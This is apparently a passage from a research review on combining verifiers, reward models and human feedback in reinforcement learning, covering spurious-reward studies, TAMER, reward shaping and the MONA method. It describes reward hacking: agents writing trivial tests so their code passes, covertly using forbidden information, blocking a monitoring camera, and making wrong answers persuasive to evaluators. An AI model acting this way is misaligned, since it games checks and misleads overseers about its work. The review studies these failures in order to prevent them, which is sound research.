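Without such a precaution, the balance between the two signals changes during training even if λ is fixed. As a learner's success rate on its training problems rises from 50% to 99%, the share of tied groups rises from under 1% to 92%. The ratings therefore come to dominate as the verifier provides less training signal, which is a problem if the reward model has exploitable errors.

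Experiments with reward models support the broader point that a scorer's usefulness depends on the learner. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that training raised the reward faster when the scores given to a policy's answers were more spread out. With a fixed amount of training, a policy could therefore learn less from an accurate reward model that scored its answers nearly equally than from a less accurate one that spread the scores more widely. In some cases, training with a learned reward model worked better than training with the true reward. Because the spread depends on the policy's answers, different language models did best with different reward models.

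### Some models improve even when the reward is random

Learners differ in relevant ways besides success rate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, separately with each of five rewards, some of which carried little or no information about correctness. All five runs used the same GRPO settings and training problems, except that the run rewarding wrong answers used only the problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

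| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and wrong-answer rewards nearly always failed to help models from other families. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and some Llama models got worse with uninformative rewards.

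Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the study gives 35.0% for answers without code, but that doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged across the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58.3% of its gain.

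The same habit of using code hurt other models' performance. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, used code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it, and nearly all its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code. When the researchers forced models to begin their answers with a sentence proposing Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6.

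In another experiment, giving the format reward only to answers without Python removed the reward's benefit for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But an OLMo model that had lost accuracy with the ordinary format reward gained 8.9 points, presumably because the new rule discouraged it from writing Python, which had been lowering its accuracy.

It is less clear how rewarding answers by coin toss can favour one habit over another, since it should reward and punish every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far an update can change the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.85 can fall to the lower limit of 0.68 but can't reach the upper limit of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore restrict decreases in that word's probability but not increases, so random updates tend to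 make high-probability words more likely. For a word with a probability of 0.5, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of the words in their runs with the same model, and accuracy often rose with clipping turned off. They argue that stronger models benefit more because random rewards misdirect less of their training. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is:

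$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

This expression explains the gains poorly. It equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so it measures the loss from using random rewards and can't account for an improvement. It is also symmetrical, so the loss is the same whether 1 or 15 of the 16 answers are correct. It does help explain why accuracy fluctuates most when about half of the answers are correct.

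Chen and colleagues' experiments are more useful than their formula. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on difficult competition problems, while stronger models improved on them. Whether a learner counts as strong depends on the problems it is trained on.

### How much of the gain was memory?

Qwen may have seen the MATH-500 problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, even though the missing text often included the actual question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the questions in a newer set of problems.

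The team then generated arithmetic expressions that couldn't have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's calculations. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards on MATH-500 mainly helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops a similar explanation by examining the model's internal layers.

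Contamination makes the original gains hard to interpret, and Shao and colleagues' own results support this. On the 2025 AIME problems, written after the models' training cutoff, rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 may also have come from the model adjusting to the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that, even before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher without the usual chat template.

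The arithmetic test doesn't rule out a role for habits, though. For long expressions with awkward decimals, there may be no better strategy for random updates to bring out. The correct reward was also more informative than usual, because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right number.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. The study used newly generated word problems and two saved versions of one model, OLMo-2-7B. One was saved at the end of general training on web text, and the other after training on a further five billion tokens of selected, more task-focused material.

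In 16 pairs of runs, both versions trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. Both versions received identical feedback, so the difference between their gains must have come from the learners.

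Individual runs varied widely around these averages, which makes random rewards too unreliable to use as a training method. One run took the later version from 13.5% to 80%, but others barely improved or got worse. In a wider set of runs in which each model wrote its own answers, random rewards raised average accuracy by more than ten points for only three of the twelve later versions, and some lost accuracy.

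Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one version's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training must have made an existing way of working easier to trigger.

Their results with correct rewards show that a learner's current score is a poor guide to what it can learn. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The formula for tied groups would not distinguish between them at the start, although one could learn far more.

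This affects how to read gains from human ratings, such as the MATH500 gain that Yin and colleagues got from training Qwen3-4B-Base on chat alone. Wu and colleagues report signs of memorised test problems in the Qwen3 series too, so some of that gain may have come from pretraining rather than from the reward model. Repeating the run with random rewards on the same chat prompts would give an estimate of how much. Memorisation is unlikely to explain everything, since a Llama model also improved in Yin and colleagues' study.

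### Habits that make practice useful

Even with a sound verifier, some models improve much more with practice than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about three billion parameters each on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

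Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning approaches that fail, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, especially checking results and abandoning failing approaches. Llama rarely showed them at any point.

They then had Llama imitate examples of these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before reinforcement learning. With this preparation, Llama matched Qwen, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers. Examples with empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length left it at about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

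This comparison is more convincing than observing that Qwen had better habits, because the researchers changed the habits and kept the model the same. It also fits how reinforcement learning works, since training can reinforce changing course only if the learner sometimes changes course and then succeeds. In another experiment, Llama matched Qwen after continued training on mathematical web pages chosen to contain these habits, without examples from the game.

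Trial and error works unusually well in Countdown, and two small models are limited evidence for a general rule. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and changing course but weakened the other two.

Human ratings could discourage useful trial and error. A reader may prefer a neat solution to one with three abandoned attempts, even if the learner needed those attempts to find the answer. If the reward model scores the whole text, these ratings could do little harm to a learner that solves puzzles directly but a lot to one that needs to search. This is an inference from the Countdown results. Trainers can avoid the risk by giving the reward model only the final reply, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with their planning models.

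### Do stronger learners exploit their scorers more?

A learner's skill also affects which mistakes in a reward it can exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a flawed reward and measured its performance on the true one. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

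In five of the nine cases, greater capability led to a lower true reward. In four of those, the drop came suddenly at a certain size. In one case, the agents controlled a car joining a motorway. They were rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, but the true goal was to keep journeys short. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged, which raised the average speed but left their own passengers stuck.

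Larger agents didn't always do worse. In a version of Riverraid that rewarded survival and discouraged shooting, they steered better, survived longer and also scored more points. The programs that computed all these rewards resemble verifiers more than human raters. Still, the sudden drops suggest that tests on a small model may miss a problem that appears in a larger one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found no such effect of size with learned reward models. It compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a second reward model as the standard of true quality. The larger policy gained less from training, but quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, and the gap between the reward and true quality was nearly the same. Repeating the experiment with a larger reward model gave similar results, but two policy sizes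 are too few to establish a trend.

The two studies also measured different things. Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, whereas the reward-model study compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points. A stronger learner could need fewer steps to reach the harmful distance, yet over-optimise no more than a weaker learner at the same distance. That would match Bhaskar and colleagues' bonus-word experiment, in which the two models differed mainly in speed.

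*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also relates quality to distance. It trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on judgements from a 70-billion-parameter model and found that performance follows roughly:

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point. Once $K$ is the larger of the two terms, moving further brings no more improvement. More comparisons raise the limit, but very slowly, since doubling it requires raising $M$ to its fourth power. The size of the policy doesn't appear in the formula, which is broadly consistent with the 2022 result.

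*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller policies trained with DPO and related methods relied more than larger ones on simple features such as length. Weak and strong learners may therefore exploit the same ratings in different ways.

Recent tests also give mixed results on whether larger models do more reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models that work with images and text, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with an improved reward and clean data. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared only above a certain scale, and only in models that had learned to predict what the flawed evaluator would accept.

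One way to reconcile these results is that greater skill has two effects. It makes honest success easier, which reduces the incentive to guess or bluff, but it also makes complicated exploits easier to find. Stronger learners should therefore hack less when the exploit is simple and the task is hard. They should hack more when honest work earns less reward than a clever exploit, as in the motorway example.

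A model's existing habits also affect what it learns from feedback. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a verifier wrongly passed any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the policy ended with a true accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the word improved an answer's reward and how often the policy already used it. A model that writes Python in most of its answers would find the "python" flaw almost at once, while one that never writes Python might not find it.

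A scorer can also become less reliable as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They compared separate models rather than following one through reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that a verifier that is good enough early in training may become inadequate later.

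### Two learners with the same mix

In an invented example, one learner, the solver, passes 90% of its mathematics problems but writes terse, confusing explanations. Another, the explainer, writes clearly and confidently but passes only 5%. Both train using standard GRPO in groups of eight, with a plain sum and λ = 0.1. Their reward model scores clear answers highly and can't reliably check mathematics.

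According to the derivation, all eight of the solver's answers pass in 43% of its groups. In these groups, the ratings alone determine which correct answers training reinforces, so the solver learns to explain itself. In another 38% of groups, exactly one answer fails. That answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, which the ratings hardly change, so the solver learns from these groups to avoid mistakes.

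Whether a learner's explanations improve depends on whether it ever writes a good one. The Countdown results are evidence that training needs some examples of a habit to work with, although that study didn't test explanations. If all eight solutions are equally terse, their ratings will be nearly tied, and dividing by the small spread in ratings will magnify differences that may be meaningless.

The explainer fails all eight attempts in 66% of its groups. The derivation implies that the ratings alone then determine which wrong answer is reinforced, even though λ is small. In 28% of groups, exactly one answer passes and gets an advantage of about +2.6, which pushes the explainer strongly towards correct work. But GRPO scales the advantages in every group to the same spread, so about two thirds of the groups teach the explainer only which wrong answers people are likely to prefer.

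Other experiments suggest two possible results. Tao and colleagues' mathematics reward model helped when it graded failing answers, probably because it could recognise better attempts. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model had trained for their approval. The explainer's reward model is more like Wen and colleagues' evaluators, so the explainer is more likely to learn to make its mistakes persuasive. Those studies used different models and rewards, so this remains a prediction.

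The derivation also predicts how the balance changes with the success rate. If the explainer's success rate rises to 20%, tied groups fall from 66% to 17%, and the verifier again becomes the main influence on what the explainer learns. If it drops to 1%, tied groups rise to 92%, and the explainer is unlikely to recover. Improvement has the opposite effect on the solver. At a success rate of 99%, ratings alone decide 92% of its groups, and it may then start to sacrifice useful detail for whatever the reward model scores highly.

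A gate would leave the solver's all-pass groups unchanged and stop the explainer from learning anything when all its answers fail. The explainer would then learn from only 34% of its groups, but those would favour correct answers. Dr. GRPO would restore the effect of λ. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, a rating one standard deviation above average would add 0.02 to an answer's advantage, while the verifier would add about 0.88 to the explainer's only correct answer in a group. This small weight on ratings would protect the explainer but teach the solver to explain itself only slowly, so the trainer would need a larger λ for the solver.

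## In long tasks, does human feedback change how fast an agent learns or what it learns?

An agent that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from an outcome score, and in a long task most agents start out this way. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a program might earn 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move that doesn't end the game. A brilliant move and a blunder mid-game both earn 0, but a person watching could often tell them apart at once. That person's feedback can speed up the agent's learning, change how it ends up playing, or both, depending on how the developer combines it with the task's reward.

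### Why late rewards teach slowly

The agent first has to reach the reward. If each step of a route offers four directions and only one is right, an agent moving at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten steps right in a row.

When an agent succeeds at a long task, it has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit. Many agents do this by estimating each move's value, the total reward they can expect after making it. In the simplest version, the agent corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next move. The first success changes only the estimate for the last move, the second also changes the estimate for the move before it, and so on. On a route of 20 moves, the agent needs at least 20 successes before it rates the first move above the alternatives. Faster methods pass credit back over many moves at once, but some of it goes to moves that didn't help.

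Developers usually also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a number γ (gamma) for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.6% of its full value.

### Feedback that already looks ahead

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided the late reward by training agents on human feedback alone. In their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a teacher watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. The agent trains a model, Ĥ, to predict this feedback for any move $a$ in any situation $s$, and then makes the move with the highest prediction:

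$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

A TAMER agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next move, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would add up the feedback it expects over many future steps. Knox and Stone argue that the next move is enough because the teacher has already thought about the future. A chess teacher who approves of a sacrifice, for example, does so because of where it will lead. The agent can therefore treat the feedback as a label for the move, just as an image classifier treats the word "cat" as a label for a picture.

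Feedback still has to be credited to the move the teacher meant. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The agent makes a new move about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one separately. When the teacher pressed a key to give feedback, Knox and Stone therefore divided the credit among the moves made 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, in proportion to the chance that the teacher had meant each one.

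In Tetris, which allowed more than a second per move, nine people trained agents that cleared an average of about 66 lines by their third game. The other learning methods in the study's table cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, but the best of them, a genetic algorithm, cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better.

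The results in Mountain Car were less dramatic. Agents trained by 19 people did better than a well-tuned ordinary learner for the first five attempts, and about equally well after that. In both games, agents trained with human feedback quickly learned to play decently, but agents that learned from the task's reward could match or overtake them with enough practice.

A teacher's skill doesn't strictly limit how well an agent can perform. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that predicts feedback with a deep neural network instead of the original's linear model. The agent outperformed its teachers, who needed only to recognise good moves, not make them.

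### Combining the teacher with the task's reward

Human feedback gives the agent information about individual moves, but people make mistakes. The task's reward is correct by definition but often arrives late. To get the benefits of both, Knox and Stone used two of the feedback models from the Mountain Car experiment, one from a typical teacher and one from the best, to guide an agent that also learned from the task's reward. The agent lost one point for every time step before it reached the top, so a higher total meant a faster climb.

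They called the combination TAMER+RL and tried eight versions of it:

| How the agent used the predicted feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Added it to the reward, with a shrinking weight | Better than the task's reward alone |
| Added the change in each situation's highest predicted feedback to the reward | Little effect |
| Used it as the starting point for its value estimates | Small, inconsistent gain |
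| Added a fixed multiple of it to its value estimates | Better |
| Took it as an extra input | Worse |
| Gained an extra option, "make the move the teacher would like best" | Better with the best teacher, much worse with the typical one |
| Added it only when choosing a move, with a shrinking weight | Best overall |
| Let the teacher's model choose some moves outright, less and less often | Second best |

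The best version chose its moves this way:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a) + w\,\hat{H}(s,a)\,\big]$$

$Q$ is the agent's estimate of the move's long-term value, which it learned only from the task's reward. The weight $w$ shrank by 2% after each episode (one complete attempt at the task). Feedback influenced which moves the agent tried but never entered the value estimates directly. A teacher's mistake could waste some of the agent's practice, but later experience could correct its effects.

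Although the teacher's influence fades, this method changed the result of learning as well as its speed in Knox and Stone's experiment. They gave the unaided agent 1,000 episodes instead of 500, and by the end it took about 99 or 103 steps per climb, depending on its starting estimates. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes still did. The weight on the teacher's influence had shrunk to less than 0.04% of its original size by the last 100 of those 500 episodes, so the guided agents probably climbed better because of what they had learned earlier, not because they were still being guided. The best possible policy was the same with or without a teacher, but the unaided agent hadn't found it.

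The starting estimates mattered because of how the agent explored. If the agent begins by overrating every move, trying a move can only lower its estimate of that move. A teacher who steers it towards good moves then makes those moves look worse than the untried ones. The combinations worked better when the agent started with low estimates, which good moves could raise.

The experiment covered one simple game and only two teachers' models. For each method with an adjustable setting, Knox and Stone also tried four to six values and reported the best. The advantage of influencing only the choice of moves may be real, but the experiment is a weak basis for ranking the methods in other tasks.

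### When feedback is late or stops

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tests a similar combination under less favourable conditions. It uses one neural network to estimate long-term value from the task's reward and another to predict human feedback. The agent adds the two estimates when choosing a move. The weight on the feedback estimate shrinks by 0.01% at each step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

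In a maze, a program imitating the teacher gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Its feedback was sometimes missing and could arrive one or two steps late. Without delays, adding the feedback to the task's reward helped an ordinary agent learn. With delays, this gain disappeared, presumably because praise for one move was credited to the next. The agent with two networks did better, even though it assumed a different pattern of delays from the program's.

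Arakawa and colleagues also stopped the feedback after 30 episodes. An agent that relied only on feedback stopped improving, while the combined agent kept learning from the task's reward. This matters because people tire of teaching. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note that people in earlier TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback at first but very little later. Li's team recorded the faces of museum visitors who were training an agent by key press, and found in a simulation that an agent could learn from feedback predicted from facial expressions alone.

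The simulated teacher in the maze gave consistent but sometimes misleading feedback. It measured distance as if there were no walls, so it gave negative feedback on necessary detours. An agent that always followed this feedback could get stuck behind a wall. An agent that also learns from the task's reward can learn to ignore such feedback, and this is easier if the weight on the feedback shrinks to zero.

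### What does a teacher's approval mean?

A key press doesn't come with instructions for using it. Zhang and colleagues describe three interpretations. One is that approval marks the best move. A method called Advise takes this view and allows for mistakes by assuming that the teacher is right with probability $C$. If a move has received $\Delta$ more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that it is the right one is:

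$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

For a teacher who is right 80% of the time, two more approvals than disapprovals make the probability about 94%.

A second interpretation treats approval as a reward, and a third treats it as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The third fits teachers who stop praising a move once the agent makes it reliably. If the agent treated their feedback as a fixed reward, the move would seem less valuable once the praise stopped. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations in which learning depended heavily on whether the feedback was the kind the method assumed.

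A more basic problem with treating approval as an ordinary reward is that the agent may find ways to collect praise without finishing the task.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of reward shaping avoids this problem. The developer first gives every situation $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential. For example, the potential could be higher the closer the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives this extra reward:

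$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof adds up the extra rewards over $T$ steps, starting from $s_0$ and discounting each one in the usual way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the task ends, the developer sets the potential of the final situation to zero. If it goes on forever, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. Either way, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀).

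This total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The extra reward can still make learning faster by giving the agent information at every step. Knox and Stone add that, under a few assumptions, a fixed extra reward must have this form to guarantee that the best policies stay the same in every task.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Of Knox and Stone's eight combinations, the one that turned the teacher's feedback into a potential had the least influence. They suggest that the feedback showed which moves were better within a situation, but not which situations were better. If a teacher praises the right push equally at the bottom of the valley and near the top, the potential is almost flat and the extra reward is close to zero.

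### Praise for walking to and fro

Ordinary praise usually doesn't have the form that the theorem requires. Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal worth 5, γ is 0.95, and a teacher gives 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. If the agent goes straight there, it earns 1 for the first step and 6 for the second, discounted once:

$$1 + 0.95\times 6 = 6.7$$

If it instead steps forward, steps back and repeats this forever, it earns 1 on every other step:

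$$1 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95^2} \approx 10.3$$

An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore walk back and forth and never reach the goal. In this example, any praise above about 0.57 per step has the same effect.

With a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, the agent earns 1.05 for the first step forward and loses 0.9 when it steps back. The totals become:

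| Reward | Going straight to the goal | Walking to and fro |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 4.75 | 0 |
| Goal plus praise | 6.70 | 10.26 |
| Goal plus potential-based reward | 6.75 | 2.00 |

The potential adds exactly 2 to both totals, so going straight keeps its lead of 4.75.

A teacher can get a similar effect by disapproving as well as approving. If each step back earns −1, walking back and forth earns only about 0.5 in total. The simulated teacher in the *DQN-TAMER* maze did this with feedback of +1 and −1, which has exactly the form in the theorem where no walls interfere and γ is 1.

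Human teachers may also disapprove too often for such loops to bring an agent net positive feedback. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019), one of the researchers trained TAMER agents to find the shortest route through a 30-cell maze. The agents planned ahead using predicted feedback, with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Between 75% and 82% of the feedback was negative, so few loops would have brought net positive feedback, but a single expert teacher in a small maze can't show how most people would behave.

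The original TAMER avoids the loop in another way, by looking only one step ahead. At every point, a step forward earns 1 and a step back earns 0, so the agent goes straight to the goal. It can't exploit later praise because that praise doesn't affect its choice.

### Changing what the agent learns on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the same short-sightedness to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up an exploit at one step and benefits from it at another. A human or automated overseer may not detect a problem in either step on its own.

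Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because rewards from later steps count towards earlier ones. At step $i$, it favours the action $a_i$ that maximises the expected value of:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)$$

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the sum with an overseer's opinion:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

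The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the overseer's approval, which reflects how much the overseer expects the action to help later. Later outcomes don't affect the reward for this step. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer considers each step promising.

The shaping theorem helps explain how much this changes. Suppose the approval is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the overseer's estimate of each situation's prospects. For an ordinary agent, the intermediate terms cancel over the whole task, so even badly wrong estimates can affect how fast it learns but not which policy is best. A MONA agent considers only one step, so nothing cancels, and the same approval largely determines which plan it chooses.

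### Writing your own exam

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

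Suppose, using invented numbers, that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1 for being correct, but the agent's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.1 in both cases, so it favors neither.

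In the experiment, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times after about 500 training steps. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. That program was a few characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which also reduced the length penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The ordinary agents earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same scores, and both agents tried the exploit during training. The methods differed in that only ordinary training also counted the program's score as a reward for writing the tests.

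The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers made the setting artificial by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. This left room for training to improve it, but they acknowledge that it may also have affected learning in subtle ways. The approval score didn't reward thorough tests, so the MONA agent's better tests probably came from habits learned in earlier training. If the model had written trivial tests from the start, removing the incentive to write them might not have been enough to improve them.

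In a second two-step task, an agent trained the ordinary way covertly used forbidden information to score higher than was possible within the rules, while an agent trained with MONA scored about as high as the rules allowed.

### How far ahead should the agent look?

The third test was a small grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole for a reward of 1, after which the camera would end the episode. But it could use a box to block the camera and then push both boxes in for a reward of 2. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01 and an episode lasted at most 50 steps, so the exploit always earned at least 1.5, more than any intended solution.

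Because the grid was simple, Farquhar and colleagues could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised its reward. They based the approval on the value estimates of an agent that solved the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. When the approval was accurate and the agent optimised only one step ahead, it pushed in a single box. As it optimised further ahead, it became more likely to block the camera.

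When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to discover the exploit. The range of such horizons was wider when the agent needed several boxes to block the camera. However, a developer wouldn't normally know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes, and would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

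Another set of runs started with an agent that always exploited the camera. MONA trained it to stop, which suggests that the method does more than keep an agent from finding the exploit. Its rewards favor the intended solution even when the agent has already learned the exploit.

### What the overseer can't recognise

MONA depends on the overseer predicting how useful an action will be, rather than observing its results. In one variation, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as the approval score. Multi-step reward hacking returned because the agent, though it could no longer benefit from its own later actions, learned to steer the fixed copy towards the rewarded outcome.

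A developer can choose how the overseer decides which actions to approve. The safest overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer complete the task itself, but then the agent can't use a plan beyond the overseer's abilities. An overseer can instead judge whether an action looks useful without having to carry out the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect this will often be the right approach. They also consider asking a prediction market or a research team, which could recognise more good plans. But these experts might predict a high reward because they had spotted an exploit, and the overseer would then approve the action without understanding why the predicted reward was high.

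MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. In the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program's move 37 looked like a mistake to experts, who later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, this would only do harm, because the final score measures exactly what the players want. In a task with a flawed outcome score, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand could be a brilliant discovery or an exploit, and MONA discourages both.

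The loss depends on what the overseer's approval predicts. If the approval perfectly predicts the value of acting optimally from then on, MONA finds the best policy. If it accurately predicts how well an expert would do from then on, MONA does at least as well as the expert and may do better. Both results assume perfect training. In the second case, the agent isn't limited to imitating the expert because it can use these predictions to compare every available action, including ones the expert wouldn't have chosen.

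MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also earn approval by making a poor action look promising, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to make wrong answers convincing. Smaller steps give the overseer less to check at once, but they make the agent depend more often on the overseer's foresight.

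Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They see it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer check. For those agents, they would accept a lower measured reward if an overseer had found each step of the plan sensible.

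## How can human judgement be made more precise before it enters the mix?

A comparison between two answers records which one the rater preferred, but not whether the reason was accuracy, tone, length or agreement with the rater. The policy can therefore raise the reward model's score by changing whichever of these qualities is easiest to change. For example, adding two paragraphs is usually easier than getting a difficult fact right.

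*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same problem for AI judges as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias in human ratings includes a preference for long answers, flattery and answers that claim to have succeeded. Training can raise the score by increasing only the part that comes from this bias. Changing the rater weight λ can't separate the bias from the rest of the score, because λ multiplies the whole score. Several recent methods therefore try to reduce the bias earlier, mostly by asking people for more than a choice between two answers.

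### From a comment to a yes-or-no question

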